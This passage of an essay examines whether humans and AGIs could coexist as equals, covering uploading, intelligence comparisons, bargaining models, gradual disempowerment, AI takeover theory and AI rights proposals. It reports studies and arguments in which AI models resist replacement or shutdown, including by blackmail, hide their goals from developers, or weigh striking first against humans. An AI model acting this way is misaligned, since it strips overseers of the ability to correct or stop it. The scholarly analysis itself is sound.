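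Even a conscious upload might not be the same person. Suppose technicians scan Dave without harming him and start up a digital copy. The original Dave would presumably keep his house and his friends, and the copy would seem to be someone new. If so, it is hard to see why destroying the original would turn the copy into Dave. But if the technicians instead replaced 1% of his brain every month for 100 months, there would be no obvious month in which Dave died.

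Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before having his own brain destroyed. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that he cites, 38% leaned towards the view that someone whose body was destroyed and rebuilt from new matter would survive, and 31% towards the view that they would die. If the second group is right, destructive uploading might give AGIs some human-like equals, but it would kill the people who had hoped to become them.

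### What "the same level" could mean

It is easy to call an exact copy of a person as intelligent as the original, but much harder to compare people with machines that work very differently. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that a single scale can measure the intelligence of any system, but he acknowledges that people may reject this. Aguirre calls "human-level AI" a problematic phrase because it is unclear which humans or abilities it refers to, or how to treat abilities that are already superhuman.

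Results from 2026 show that AI's abilities are uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Few people could solve any of them. But a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, September 2026).

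There is a similar contrast in AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the scientists who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

Suppose a machine scores 98 out of 100 for mathematics and 50 for managing long projects, while a woman scores 40 and 90. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem. If mathematics counts for a share *w* of intelligence and managing projects for the rest, the two are equally intelligent when

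98w + 50(1 − w) = 40w + 90(1 − w)

This gives *w* ≈ 0.41, so the machine is more intelligent if mathematics counts for more than 41%, and the woman is if it counts for less. No fact about either of them determines how much mathematics should count. A university hiring a mathematician would choose the machine, and a builder hiring a site manager would choose the woman.

One could avoid having to weight tasks by requiring equality at every one. But AI improves faster at some tasks than others, so by the time it matched people at its worst tasks, it would be far ahead of them at others. A system that only just counted as an AGI would already be superhuman at much intellectual work. By this definition, machines could go from being less capable than people in some ways to being more capable overall without ever being their equals.

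A looser kind of equality seems more realistic. A surgeon and a novelist are good at different things, and people can treat them as equals without working out which is more intelligent. Humans and AGIs might similarly each be better at some important things. Each side would then have something to offer the other, but only as long as humans were still better at something important.

### How long rough equality could last

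The economics writer Noah Smith does not expect equal intelligence to last long. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) accepts that any single measure of intelligence can be disputed and that people still do some kinds of thinking better than AI. But he argues that these advantages will probably not last, because companies are spending so much on computing power and AI is helping to improve itself. He expects developers to fix AI's poor long-term memory and its inability to learn on the job.

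Smith's article begins with his pet rabbit biting his finger by accident. He says that a tiger's bite would have killed him, and that people generally choose pets they can restrain. He compares living with AI to "sleeping next to a tiger" for the rest of our lives.

He bases part of his forecast on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

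These figures allow a rough estimate of how long equality might last. Suppose we call AI roughly equal to people from the time it can complete a week's work half the time until it can complete a year's work half the time. If progress is steady,

length of the period = doubling time × log₂(longest task ÷ shortest task)

A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000, so the longest task is 50 times as long as the shortest, and going from one to the other takes about 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, the period would last less than a year and a half. It would last a little under two years at one doubling every four months, and about three years at the slower rate since 2019.

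The estimate uses an arbitrary range, from a week to a year, and is based mostly on software tasks, where AI is unusually strong. METR said in May 2026 that its current tests could not reliably measure tasks longer than 16 hours. But even making the longest task ten times as long would add only 3.3 doublings, or just over a year at one doubling every four months.

Chalmers discusses an example of an intelligence explosion in which each machine takes two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The first successor would arrive after two years, the second a year later and the third six months after that. Unless physical limits intervened, speed and intelligence would grow without bound before the end of the fourth year. After three years, the machines would be only 21% more intelligent than the first one, but they would think four times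 as fast. Anyone who looked only at intelligence might still call them roughly equal to humans.

Others expect slower progress. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his writing on AI and computing power. LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, and the institute has said that the typical expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

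Slower AI progress would help equality last only if progress levelled off close to the human level, and there is no obvious reason why it should. If AI stalled now, it would remain better than people at some things and worse at others. If it slowed down only after overtaking people at everything, they would be its inferiors for a long time.

AI might never become much more intelligent than people, because it learns largely from what they write. It could still surpass them in any field where it can check its own answers, as it often can in mathematics. Programs that learned the game of Go by playing against themselves, for example, soon played better than any human. People might stay equal to AI for much longer in fields where success is harder to check, such as writing a good novel or judging a friend's character.

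### People who stay as they are

Enhancement would make only the people who had it equal to machines. Musk told Fridman that implants would also speed up communication with other people, but only if they had a Neuralink too, because otherwise they could not absorb the signals fast enough. A hospital whose doctors communicated this way would have little use for a doctor who still had to listen and talk. In Wikler's view, enhanced people might even be entitled to take away some of the rights of people who could no longer cope.

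Some people would have good reasons to refuse. A healthy man might not want brain surgery, and someone who believes that uploading is death would, in her view, have to risk her life to avoid becoming a pet. Her refusal would be reasonable, since even Chalmers has not ruled out that uploading is death.

Others would be unable to afford an implant. Kurzweil argues that new technologies start out expensive and unreliable but soon become cheap and good, as mobile phones did. That may well happen with implants, but waiting for an implant could harm people more than waiting for a phone. A farmer who bought his first phone ten years after everyone else could call the same people as they could. If he got an implant ten years late, people who already had one might have spent those years buying the best land and rewriting the law to suit themselves.

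Enhanced humans might also be worse masters than machines. Unlike a machine, a person with an implant might want slaves for the honour of having them, as some slaveholders did. Enhanced people would still have human rivalries and resentments, and they would know from experience what humiliates people. They might also be kinder than a machine, since many of them would have unenhanced parents and friends, although historically being related to a master did not free a slave.

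The Old Order Amish in the United States are a more hopeful example. They refuse to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid, but they are full citizens who own farms and businesses. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. People who refused enhancement might live in similar communities, with the same rights as everyone else. But the Amish rely on other Americans to respect their rights, and outsiders organised much of the Wisconsin defence because the Amish traditionally avoid going to court.

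## How control can be unequal between equally intelligent parties

Amish farmers are as intelligent as other Americans, but other Americans outnumber them by several hundred to one and run the courts, the police and the army. People could be in a similar position relative to machines no more intelligent than they are. A *control asymmetry* is a lasting difference in who can direct, alter, stop or exclude whom. A large enough asymmetry could make one side subordinate to the other even if both were equally intelligent.

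One of two equally intelligent parties could have more control because it is faster, can copy itself, can cooperate with its copies, owns more computers and energy, controls information, or can manage without the other. Some of these factors favour AI, and others currently favour humans.

### Speed and copying

Suppose an AI reasons exactly as well as an average person but thinks 50 times as fast. If a parliament took a week to debate a law, the AI would have the equivalent of almost a year to prepare its response. To match the thinking time of all eight billion humans, it would need this many copies of itself:

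8,000,000,000 ÷ 50 = 160,000,000

That is slightly fewer than the population of Bangladesh. The calculation assumes that people think around the clock. If they think for only 16 hours a day and the AIs never stop, about 107 million copies would be enough.

More thinking time does not guarantee more achievement. Faster thinking would not make wheat ripen sooner, and 160 million copies of one mind might all make the same mistake, which is less likely among eight billion people with different experiences. But speed could still make people hard to include. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* that financial markets might become too fast for humans to take part in, and that AI work might be too fast, large and complex for them to supervise.

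Copying gives AI another advantage. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a doctor, but a company with one good AI doctor could run a thousand copies the same day if it had enough computers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to draw investors towards businesses that rely on AI.

Copying AIs mainly helps whoever decides what to copy, so an individual AI might not benefit from it. If the AI objected to how its employer treated it, the employer could replace it with a copy made before it began to object.

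### Cooperation among copies

In Lovett and Pettit's park, two people who wanted to attack the jogger would probably never find out about each other. Copies of one AI would have much less trouble finding each other, because each could predict the others' thoughts from its own. If they all wanted to overrule people, they could quickly become what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team.

But copies of an AI do not necessarily work toward the same outcome. Two copies of a chess program will each play to win against the other. Copies working for rival banks would have different instructions and, after a year, very different memories.

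The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that cooperation between AIs depends partly on whether they can make deals with one another more easily than with humans, and on whether humans have anything to offer. If several AIs were competing for power, people might be able to side with some against the others. That would be much harder if the AIs shared a goal, so a shared goal should worry people more than a shared design.

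### Computers, energy and information

An AI needs a computer and electricity to run, so whoever controls a data centre can slow down or stop the AIs in it. People and their companies currently own the data centres, so even an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as its owner depends on the owner for electricity.

If AIs ran the power grid and nobody else knew how to operate it, they would gain a similar hold over people, even without owning the grid.

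Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs might also compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. For example, if a field earned more with solar panels than with crops, an AI business could outbid a farmer for it. Food could become expensive even while films, medical advice and other products of intellectual work cost almost nothing.

Information is another source of control. Developers can read an AI's messages and test how it behaves in invented situations, while the AI has no comparable way to test its developers. But AI could also help a government read everyone's messages and predict protests.

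### What each side has without the other

In a negotiation, a party's *fallback* is what it would have if it reached no agreement. Someone with another job offer can ask for more money than an equally good candidate who has none. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula that shows how much difference a better fallback can make.

Suppose humans and AIs can produce 100 units of goods a year by working together. Humans would receive *h* units and AIs would receive *a*, with the two shares adding up to 100. Their fallbacks are *F* for humans and *G* for AIs. Nash's solution is the division that makes this product as large as possible:

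(h − F) × (a − G)

Each bracket is what one side gains by agreeing. The two gains have a fixed total, and the product of two numbers with a fixed total is largest when the numbers are equal. So each side gets its fallback plus half of what the agreement adds:

h = F + (100 − F − G) ÷ 2

If humans could produce 5 units alone, AIs could produce 65 alone, and working together added 30, each side would get 15 of the added units, leaving humans with 20 and AIs with 80. If each could produce 35 alone, they would get 50 each.

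| Humans' fallback | AIs' fallback | What agreement adds | Humans get | AIs get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 35 | 60 | 35 | 65 |
| 5 | 65 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 95 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| 65 | 5 | 30 | 80 | 20 |

The formula does not include intelligence. In the second row, humans get 15 units less than in the first only because they have become worse at managing alone, perhaps by selling their farms or forgetting how to run them. In the fourth row, AIs have nothing to gain from dealing with humans. The last row is closer to the present, when people can get by without AI but AI cannot keep its own computers running.

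Nash assumed that both sides know what each outcome is worth to the other, bargain equally well, waste nothing and keep their agreements. He also assumed that removing an option they would not have chosen does not change the result. The numbers here also depend on every unit being worth as much as the last and on eight billion people bargaining as a single party. If humans would starve on 5 units, they would be more anxious to reach a deal and might accept less than 20. They might also do worse if AIs could play countries off against each other.

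In another economic model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the party that loses less by waiting gets more. This might help humans, because a week's delay could seem like a year to a mind that thinks 50 times as fast. But it would not help them much if the AI could pause itself until they were ready.

An unequal bargain does not make anyone a slave. People with 20 units might be poor but free if they could live on 5. But if people needed 15 to survive, AIs could demand almost anything by threatening to stop trading. The formula also leaves out violence. A party that could take all 100 units by force might see no reason to negotiate.

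### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. People influence these institutions deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but also just by being necessary to them. Both kinds of influence could weaken as AI replaces human work. The researchers call this *gradual disempowerment*, and it could happen without any AI plotting to take over.

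A woman can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because someone needs her work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what those people want.

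Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why many states paid for schools and extended political rights. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. It could also have police robots, which would not refuse to fire on a crowd out of sympathy.

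The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas that badly harmed their followers have usually died out when those followers fared worse than others. If AIs could spread such ideas among themselves, the ideas might survive whatever happened to the people who believed them.

None of this requires AI to be more intelligent than humans. An AI could replace an accountant by doing her job equally well for a tenth of the cost. If one firm kept its human accountants on principle, its competitors could charge less and take its customers.

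People would probably lose work to teams of humans and AI before losing it to AI alone, according to *Who's in Charge?*. These teams could succeed even if their human members mostly passed on what the AI told them. Important work might then drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may live well but their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs. They compare the first to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can now reach far larger audiences but whose cultures remain marginal in the states that govern them. They liken humans in the second to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

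In an economy that had no use for humans, they would have less protection than cattle, because a farmer loses money if his cattle starve. But people could avoid starving if they still owned the machines or the government paid them a good income.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that such payments would make citizens dependent on the government. The government would no longer need their taxes, but it would decide whether they could pay their rent. People might be comfortable, but they would find it risky to criticise the government.

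### Whether people would let it happen

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out most of how people would respond. He says that all its feedback loops make matters worse, and that it shows society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

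People might also react long before AI has the powers they fear. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could similarly cause sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". The resulting conflicts might slow AI down, reverse its spread or send different countries in different directions.

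This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would resist, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Neither side can show how strong the resistance would be.

Resistance is also easier when the other side needs something from the people resisting. Factory owners often gave in to strikers because idle factories made no money. The English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s had less success, partly because the government sent soldiers against them. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing while companies and governments still depend on people. People who waited to resist until AI had taken over their work would have far less bargaining power.

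Voting does not depend on having a job, but it may not solve this problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is mainly about liability for what AI agents do, responds to the worry about disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that elections could continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI to tell them what the law was and how to change it. Votes also have little effect unless someone carries out the result.

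People can depend on AI and still control it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. It defines humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to recover it. A city that pays a company to run its buses stays in control only as long as it can hire another company or run the buses itself.

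### When AI power means human loss

Bales argues that AI could gain power without taking it from humans, because *power-to*, the ability to do things, is different from *power-over*, the ability to make others do things they otherwise would not. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, but the patients she saves can also do more.

People often argue that AIs would seek power because money, equipment and knowledge are useful for almost any goal. That argument is about power-to, the ability to achieve goals. It does not follow that humans would lose power, unless AIs gained their new abilities at human expense or used them to control people.

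Even power-over need not be harmful. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and which positions they play. The players accept this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and careers. Bales uses *domination* only for illegitimate power over others, which always leaves someone with less power.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes building AI that tries to increase people's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. The paper says it is debatable whether a robot that seeks power is a problem if human power grows too. But it also says that such a robot might manipulate people's beliefs, or refuse to let them pause or destroy it, when this would increase human power overall. People could then be unable to stop the robot even though it had made them able to do far more than before.

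Ordinary people can also become richer while losing power. Suppose they receive 60 of the 100 units an economy produces. The economy then grows to 2,000 units, while their share falls to 5%. They now receive 100 units, two-thirds more than before, but AIs and their owners receive 1,900. If both groups wanted the same land, AIs and their owners could outbid ordinary people because they would have 19 times as much to spend.

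Bales identifies two ways besides domination that people could lose power. In *incapacitation*, they lose the ability to build decent lives, for example because AIs have taken the resources they need. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. These can happen separately. If humans kept the Earth while AIs settled the rest of the galaxy, humans would have almost no say in the future of civilisation as a whole but might still run their own affairs. They would be more like citizens of a small country with an enormous neighbour than like pets.

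Whether an AI would try to take control depends largely on its goals. An AI designed to advise on one share purchase in the next minute would have little reason to take over anything. An AI designed to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, could always use more resources and might treat even minor human interference as a problem.

AIs would have most reason to control people if people could still do useful work for them or threaten them. A weak AI could not control people, and an extremely capable one might not bother. Bales calls the range of abilities in between a "Goldilocks zone". This weakens the hope that equal intelligence would keep people safe, because AIs as intelligent as humans are more likely to fall within that range than a superintelligence is. Such AIs might find people both useful and dangerous, as slaveholders found the people they enslaved.

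But AIs in that position would also have reason to trade instead, since people could still retaliate with help from any AIs on their side. Whether AIs chose trade would again depend on each side's fallback, meaning how much damage people could do and how much AIs would lose if trade stopped.

Bales thinks the evidence for radical disempowerment is speculative and leans towards scepticism about an AI takeover. His paper is mainly about AIs that seize power, so it does not refute Kulveit and colleagues, who think people could lose their influence even if every AI did what its owner asked.

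### When humans are the owners

At present, humans own AI systems and can retrain, copy, pause and delete them. No slaveholder had as much control over a slave. A master could whip a man for wanting to escape, but he could not remove the wish or return the man to an earlier state of mind. If an AI had the same moral status as a person, humans and the AI could still be unequal because humans would be the masters.

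The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that people should think of robots as "servants you own". She thinks a robot can be a servant without being a person, so owning one doesn't mean owning a person, and that it would be wrong to let people believe such robots are persons. Humans design robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, so humans are responsible for what robots do.

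Bryson gives two main reasons for rejecting robots as companions or equals. People have limited time and affection, and they may spend them on machines instead of one another. Organisations may also use machines to avoid responsibility. She gives the example of an unstaffed railway station where an early Sunday train fails to stop. Nobody is there to apologise or to find the passengers a taxi to the airport, and the company has saved the cost of employing someone to do so.

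She also distrusts people's instincts about robots. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that didn't work at all, yet well-educated colleagues told her it would be unethical to unplug it. On one of her slides in *Ethics panel*, she says people want to make AI "equals" over which they have "complete dominion", which is a contradiction.

In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) agrees that nobody should own a being with moral claims of its own. But she expects people to own whatever they manufacture, so she concludes that they should not manufacture such beings. She had stopped using the line "robots should be slaves" in talks because she realised that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history.

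Her position is consistent with owning an AI as intelligent as a person, since she denies that intelligence alone gives a machine moral claims. It is less helpful if a company builds an AI that does have such claims, whether by accident or because customers want one. Saying that the company should not have built it would not settle what the company now owes the AI.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that two beings deserve different moral consideration only if there is some relevant difference between them. It seems possible to build an AI that has no such difference from a human. That AI would deserve the same consideration as a human, even though it is artificial.

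In one of Schwitzgebel and Garza's examples, a man builds a robot with a mind like a human's. It costs him $10 a month to maintain, and after a couple of years he decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot objects, he can say that it should be grateful to have lived at all. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that he instead has special duties to the robot because he brought it into existence, as parents do to their children.

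Bryson could accept this argument and say it shows why nobody should build the robot. Schwitzgebel and Garza also advise developers to avoid making AI whose moral status is unclear. The two sides disagree mainly about AIs that clearly deserve human-level consideration. Bryson would prevent them from existing, while Schwitzgebel and Garza would allow them but demand proper treatment. In a 2020 chapter, they argue that such AIs should have self-respect and the freedom to question the values their makers gave them.

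An owner might try to avoid the problem by making an AI that wants to serve. Mawhorter thinks this would be just as bad as enslaving it against its will, since its makers could have chosen differently. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales argues that an AI about as cognitively sophisticated as a human has impaired autonomy if its only desires concern its service. He says the same of an AI built to want to promote the good.

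One could reply that nobody chooses their first desires. A sheepdog may love herding because people bred it to, and parents try to make their children kind. But a kind child can still decide to become a sailor or a nun. An AI built to care only about its owner's wishes would have no other desires that might lead it to do something else, and its maker would have designed it that way for the owner's benefit. Unlike Elster's fox, who wanted the grapes before he changed his mind, this AI would never have had a conflicting desire to give up.

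### A constitution for a natural slave

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested what happens when an AI is trained to think of itself as a subordinate. For their paper, *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, they wrote three "constitutions", or lists of principles for training AI models. They based one on Aristotle's account of virtue and another on his account of the natural slave. The third was a general set of principles about being helpful and harmless.

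Under the virtuous constitution, the AI was to treat every instruction as an "object of judgment and evaluation, not as command", and not to take part in its own degradation. Under the subordinate constitution, it was to accept human authority, leave ultimate goals to humans, regard its dependence as good for itself, and preserve "the hierarchy that places humanity in the highest position of power".

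The researchers started with prompts such as a request for help stealing a wallet. An AI model wrote an answer, then criticised and rewrote it to fit one of the constitutions. The researchers then trained the models on the rewritten answers. A model trained on the virtuous constitution and one trained on the subordinate constitution might both refuse to help the thief, but the first would cite its own integrity and the second its duty to serve humanity.

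The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with 779 statements on topics such as gaining power, avoiding human monitoring and standing their ground. In a more realistic test, they gave models office jobs in 240 invented scenarios. Emails might reveal that the organisation planned to replace the model or make it seek approval before acting. The researchers measured how often the model resisted, either by asking the organisation to reconsider or by more extreme means such as blackmail. Other tests measured how readily the models would help with weapons, cybercrime, harassment and similar harms.

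The subordinate models resisted human control least, and the virtuous models resisted it most. But the subordinate models were also the most willing to help people do harm. The pattern was broadly the same in a small model and two larger ones.

Part of this result is unsurprising because the researchers told one group of models to obey and the other to use their own judgement. The title also makes the virtuous models sound more dangerous than the tests show. A model could score higher for existential risk by wanting to improve itself or by arguing politely against a decision, and neither means it wants to hurt anyone. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure an AI's ultimate goals. The experiment also does not show that any of the models had feelings or could flourish.

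The finding about harmful requests is more informative. Training on the subordinate constitution made models easier to misuse, even though it included instructions to obey "lawful and reasoned commands" and to support human flourishing. An AI that leaves moral judgement to its user relies on the user not to ask for something harmful.

That matters for people as well as for AI. The sultan's Janissaries were slaves, but his free subjects had good reason to fear them. A few people who owned millions of obedient AIs as intelligent as humans could gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

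## What rules and institutions would have to do to keep status equal

People who hope to live as equals with powerful AIs hope that rules could keep either side from being the other's inferior, even if their power is very unequal. Rules already do this for landlords and tenants. A landlord with forty flats has far more money than the tenant in one of them, and probably a better lawyer. But if he enters her flat without permission, she can take him to court, and if he raises the rent, she can move. He cannot change housing law by himself, and they each have one vote at elections.

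### Five questions for the weaker party

Hamilton quotes an early version of Pettit's definition of domination, in which the stronger party can interfere "with impunity and at will". Pettit's remedy is "antipower", enough power for the weaker party to hold the stronger one accountable.

A party that has to answer objections cannot interfere at will, and one that can lose its position cannot interfere with impunity. It also has less capacity to interfere with people who can say no or go elsewhere. Pettit does not put it this way, but his definition suggests five questions about any arrangement between a strong party and a weak one:

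1. Can the weaker party object, to someone who has to listen and does not work for the stronger party?
2. Can it refuse what the stronger party wants?
3. Can it leave, and live decently afterwards?
4. Can it replace whoever is in charge?
5. Can it stop the rules from changing without its agreement?

A protection counts only if it would still hold when the stronger party wanted to break it. By 1828 the Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper. They objected when Georgia claimed power over their land, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state's laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1835 a small group without the Cherokee government's authority signed a treaty giving up the land, and in 1838 soldiers began forcing the remaining Cherokee to move west. The Cherokee were as intelligent as the people who removed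 them, but their only protection was a court ruling that Georgia could ignore.

Hardly anyone could answer yes to all five questions about every relationship. The power to replace those in charge matters most where people have nowhere else to go. A customer can't sack the manager of a supermarket, but she doesn't need to if she can shop at another supermarket nearby.

The answers to the other four questions depend on the answer to the fifth, because a party that can rewrite the rules can abolish courts and elections. Some rules do hold against a much larger party. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. But California does not control the army, and many other small states would defend the rule.

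### Shared law instead of shared values

Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) argues that people should care less about what robots want than about whether robots and humans can live under the same laws. Hanson describes asking his students that year what sort of robots they would like to have. Most wanted them short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. He then asked how they would treat him if he chose to become a robot, and they said he should lose all his human privileges.

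Hanson compares living among robots to moving abroad. Someone choosing a country would ask whether she could earn a living there, whether things were cheap, and whether anyone was likely to rob her, not whether the people were stupid or how they had answered surveys about their values. Once robots were vastly more capable than people, humans would be like pensioners who had retired abroad with savings but little to sell. If the robots respected property, those savings would buy a "comfortable if not central place" in their world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he makes a similar point against Chalmers, that people have learned to keep the peace with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties, none of which requires both sides to want the same things.

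*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better than one that merely traded with them. It compares trading with the world economy to having a world economy whose greatest wish was to please you. Hanson could agree and still prefer law, because nobody knows how to ensure that an AI has that wish. But a commenter on Hanson's post points out that if engineers can build robots to obey the law, they could presumably give them other good values too. Law therefore has an advantage over values only if something besides the robots' own goodwill makes them obey it.

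A human police force can hardly enforce the rules when robots hold most of the power. Hanson argues that robots might keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. A robot that took a human's savings would then be breaking a rule that protected every other robot's property.

People have often kept one law for themselves and another for outsiders. In 1832 Georgia gave Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery, and other white Georgians had to respect the winners' deeds. Hanson could reply that robots would find it harder to divide the law this way. If there were many generations of robots, each would expect newer models to overtake it, so a rule that let the more capable rob the less capable would threaten nearly all of them. That gives robots a good reason not to deny legal protection to the less capable, but they could still deny it to humans for being made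 of flesh.

The comparison with pensioners is also more optimistic than it looks. Pensioners can vote, many have children who work, and younger people treat them well partly because they expect to be old themselves. Robots would not have this last reason to treat humans well, because they will never become human.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Hanson assumes that robots could have good reasons to keep the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) try to give those reasons. They argue that under present law an AGI would be its company's property. If it shared 40% of the company's goals, the company would replace it with one that shared 80%. The AGI would resist, since it could achieve nothing once it was off, and its resistance would give people more reason to shut it down. The two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do best by striking first,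 whatever the other did, although both would do better if neither struck.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AGIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them, as companies can. An AGI might then trade people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Each deal of this kind leaves both sides better off, which gives them a reason to avoid a war that would end all future deals. A promise not to switch AGIs off would not help much, because AGIs could not trust people to keep it. A contract not to destroy each other would not work either, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

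War also destroys things. If AIs have a chance *p* of winning and the war would destroy a share *d* of everything, then

value of war to AIs = p × (1 − d)

value of war to humans = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the total, so fighting is worth 40% of the total to each. Both would prefer any deal that gave them more than 40%, and such a deal is possible because they could split the 20% that war would destroy.

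By the same formula, peace might bring humans little. If AIs had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, fighting would be worth about 93% to them and 5% to humans. Both sides would still prefer a deal, but humans could not expect more than about 7% from it. As in the bargaining example, their share would depend on how they would fare without an agreement.

Trade can continue even if AIs are better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips. If it was short of energy, which people do need, it would be better off doing the work itself and letting people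 "starve in the dark".

Salib and Goldstein argue that law would matter even between parties like these. They say that judges, police officers and companies generally follow written law, so changing it would change how they treat AIs. AIs with property would also have something to lose. Courts could fine an AI, or ban it from trading, if it increased its own abilities without permission or bought weapons. Even an off switch that might fail would make an attack risky for AIs, as would a device that could cripple the production of advanced chips.

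All this assumes that humans can still hurt AIs or be useful to them. If an AI could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and needed nothing from them, rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." AIs might also spend their earnings on becoming that powerful. Salib and Goldstein accept this danger but argue that, without rights, moderately powerful AIs would attack sooner. Their reply depends on their model, in which conflict without rights is practically certain.

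Salib and Goldstein's proposal would also leave AIs below humans. They would deny AIs a right to reproduce, to improve themselves or to keep their affairs private, and they take no firm view on whether AIs should vote. They point out that foreigners living in the United States have secure contracts although they cannot vote in federal elections. But many of those foreigners can become citizens or go home. If AIs had the same moral status as humans, it would be hard to call this arrangement equal. Salib and Goldstein say they are considering only human safety, and that AI welfare may come to matter morally.

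Full political equality for AIs would be difficult because AIs can be copied. In a country with 50 million voters, a company might make 60 million copies of one AI in the week before an election. If every copy could vote, humans would immediately lose control of the law, but denying all of them the vote would leave AIs with no say in it. A fair rule would probably have to limit copying, which no democracy has had to do with its citizens.

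### Whether freedom would make AIs honest

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett expects AIs with their own goals to appear before any of them could take over the world. If people can alter or delete such an AI whenever they like, it has good reason to hide what it wants. Barnett would let it own itself, work for pay and pursue its goals openly. He gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it were about as capable as a human, it would do better by earning money to buy paperclips than by stealing them and risking deactivation. If AIs turned out to be friendly, people would also lose little from the policy, since the AIs could give them their wages.

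A commenter replies that handing burglars the money would also stop them from sneaking around at night. An AI will look for ways to break any law it would gain by breaking. The paperclip-making AI might get more paperclips by owning property, and more still by secretly starting a pandemic, since AIs do not get ill.

Barnett answers that humans also want different things and mostly live in peace. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because they fail to strike a bargain, not just because their aims differ. The commenter replies that most people badly want to fit in, while an AI might not. The commenter also argues that a bargain with someone who can release a plague is extortion, and that the same AI could come back five minutes later and ask for more.

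The commenter is right about crimes that an AI could hide, but Barnett's argument does not depend on preventing every crime. Ending Prohibition put most bootleggers out of business, though some turned to other crimes. AIs that could legally earn money would have one less reason to deceive people, and inspectors could focus on finding laboratories. Barnett would also keep some controls on AIs, so he does not rely on AIs being grateful.

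### AIs that check one another

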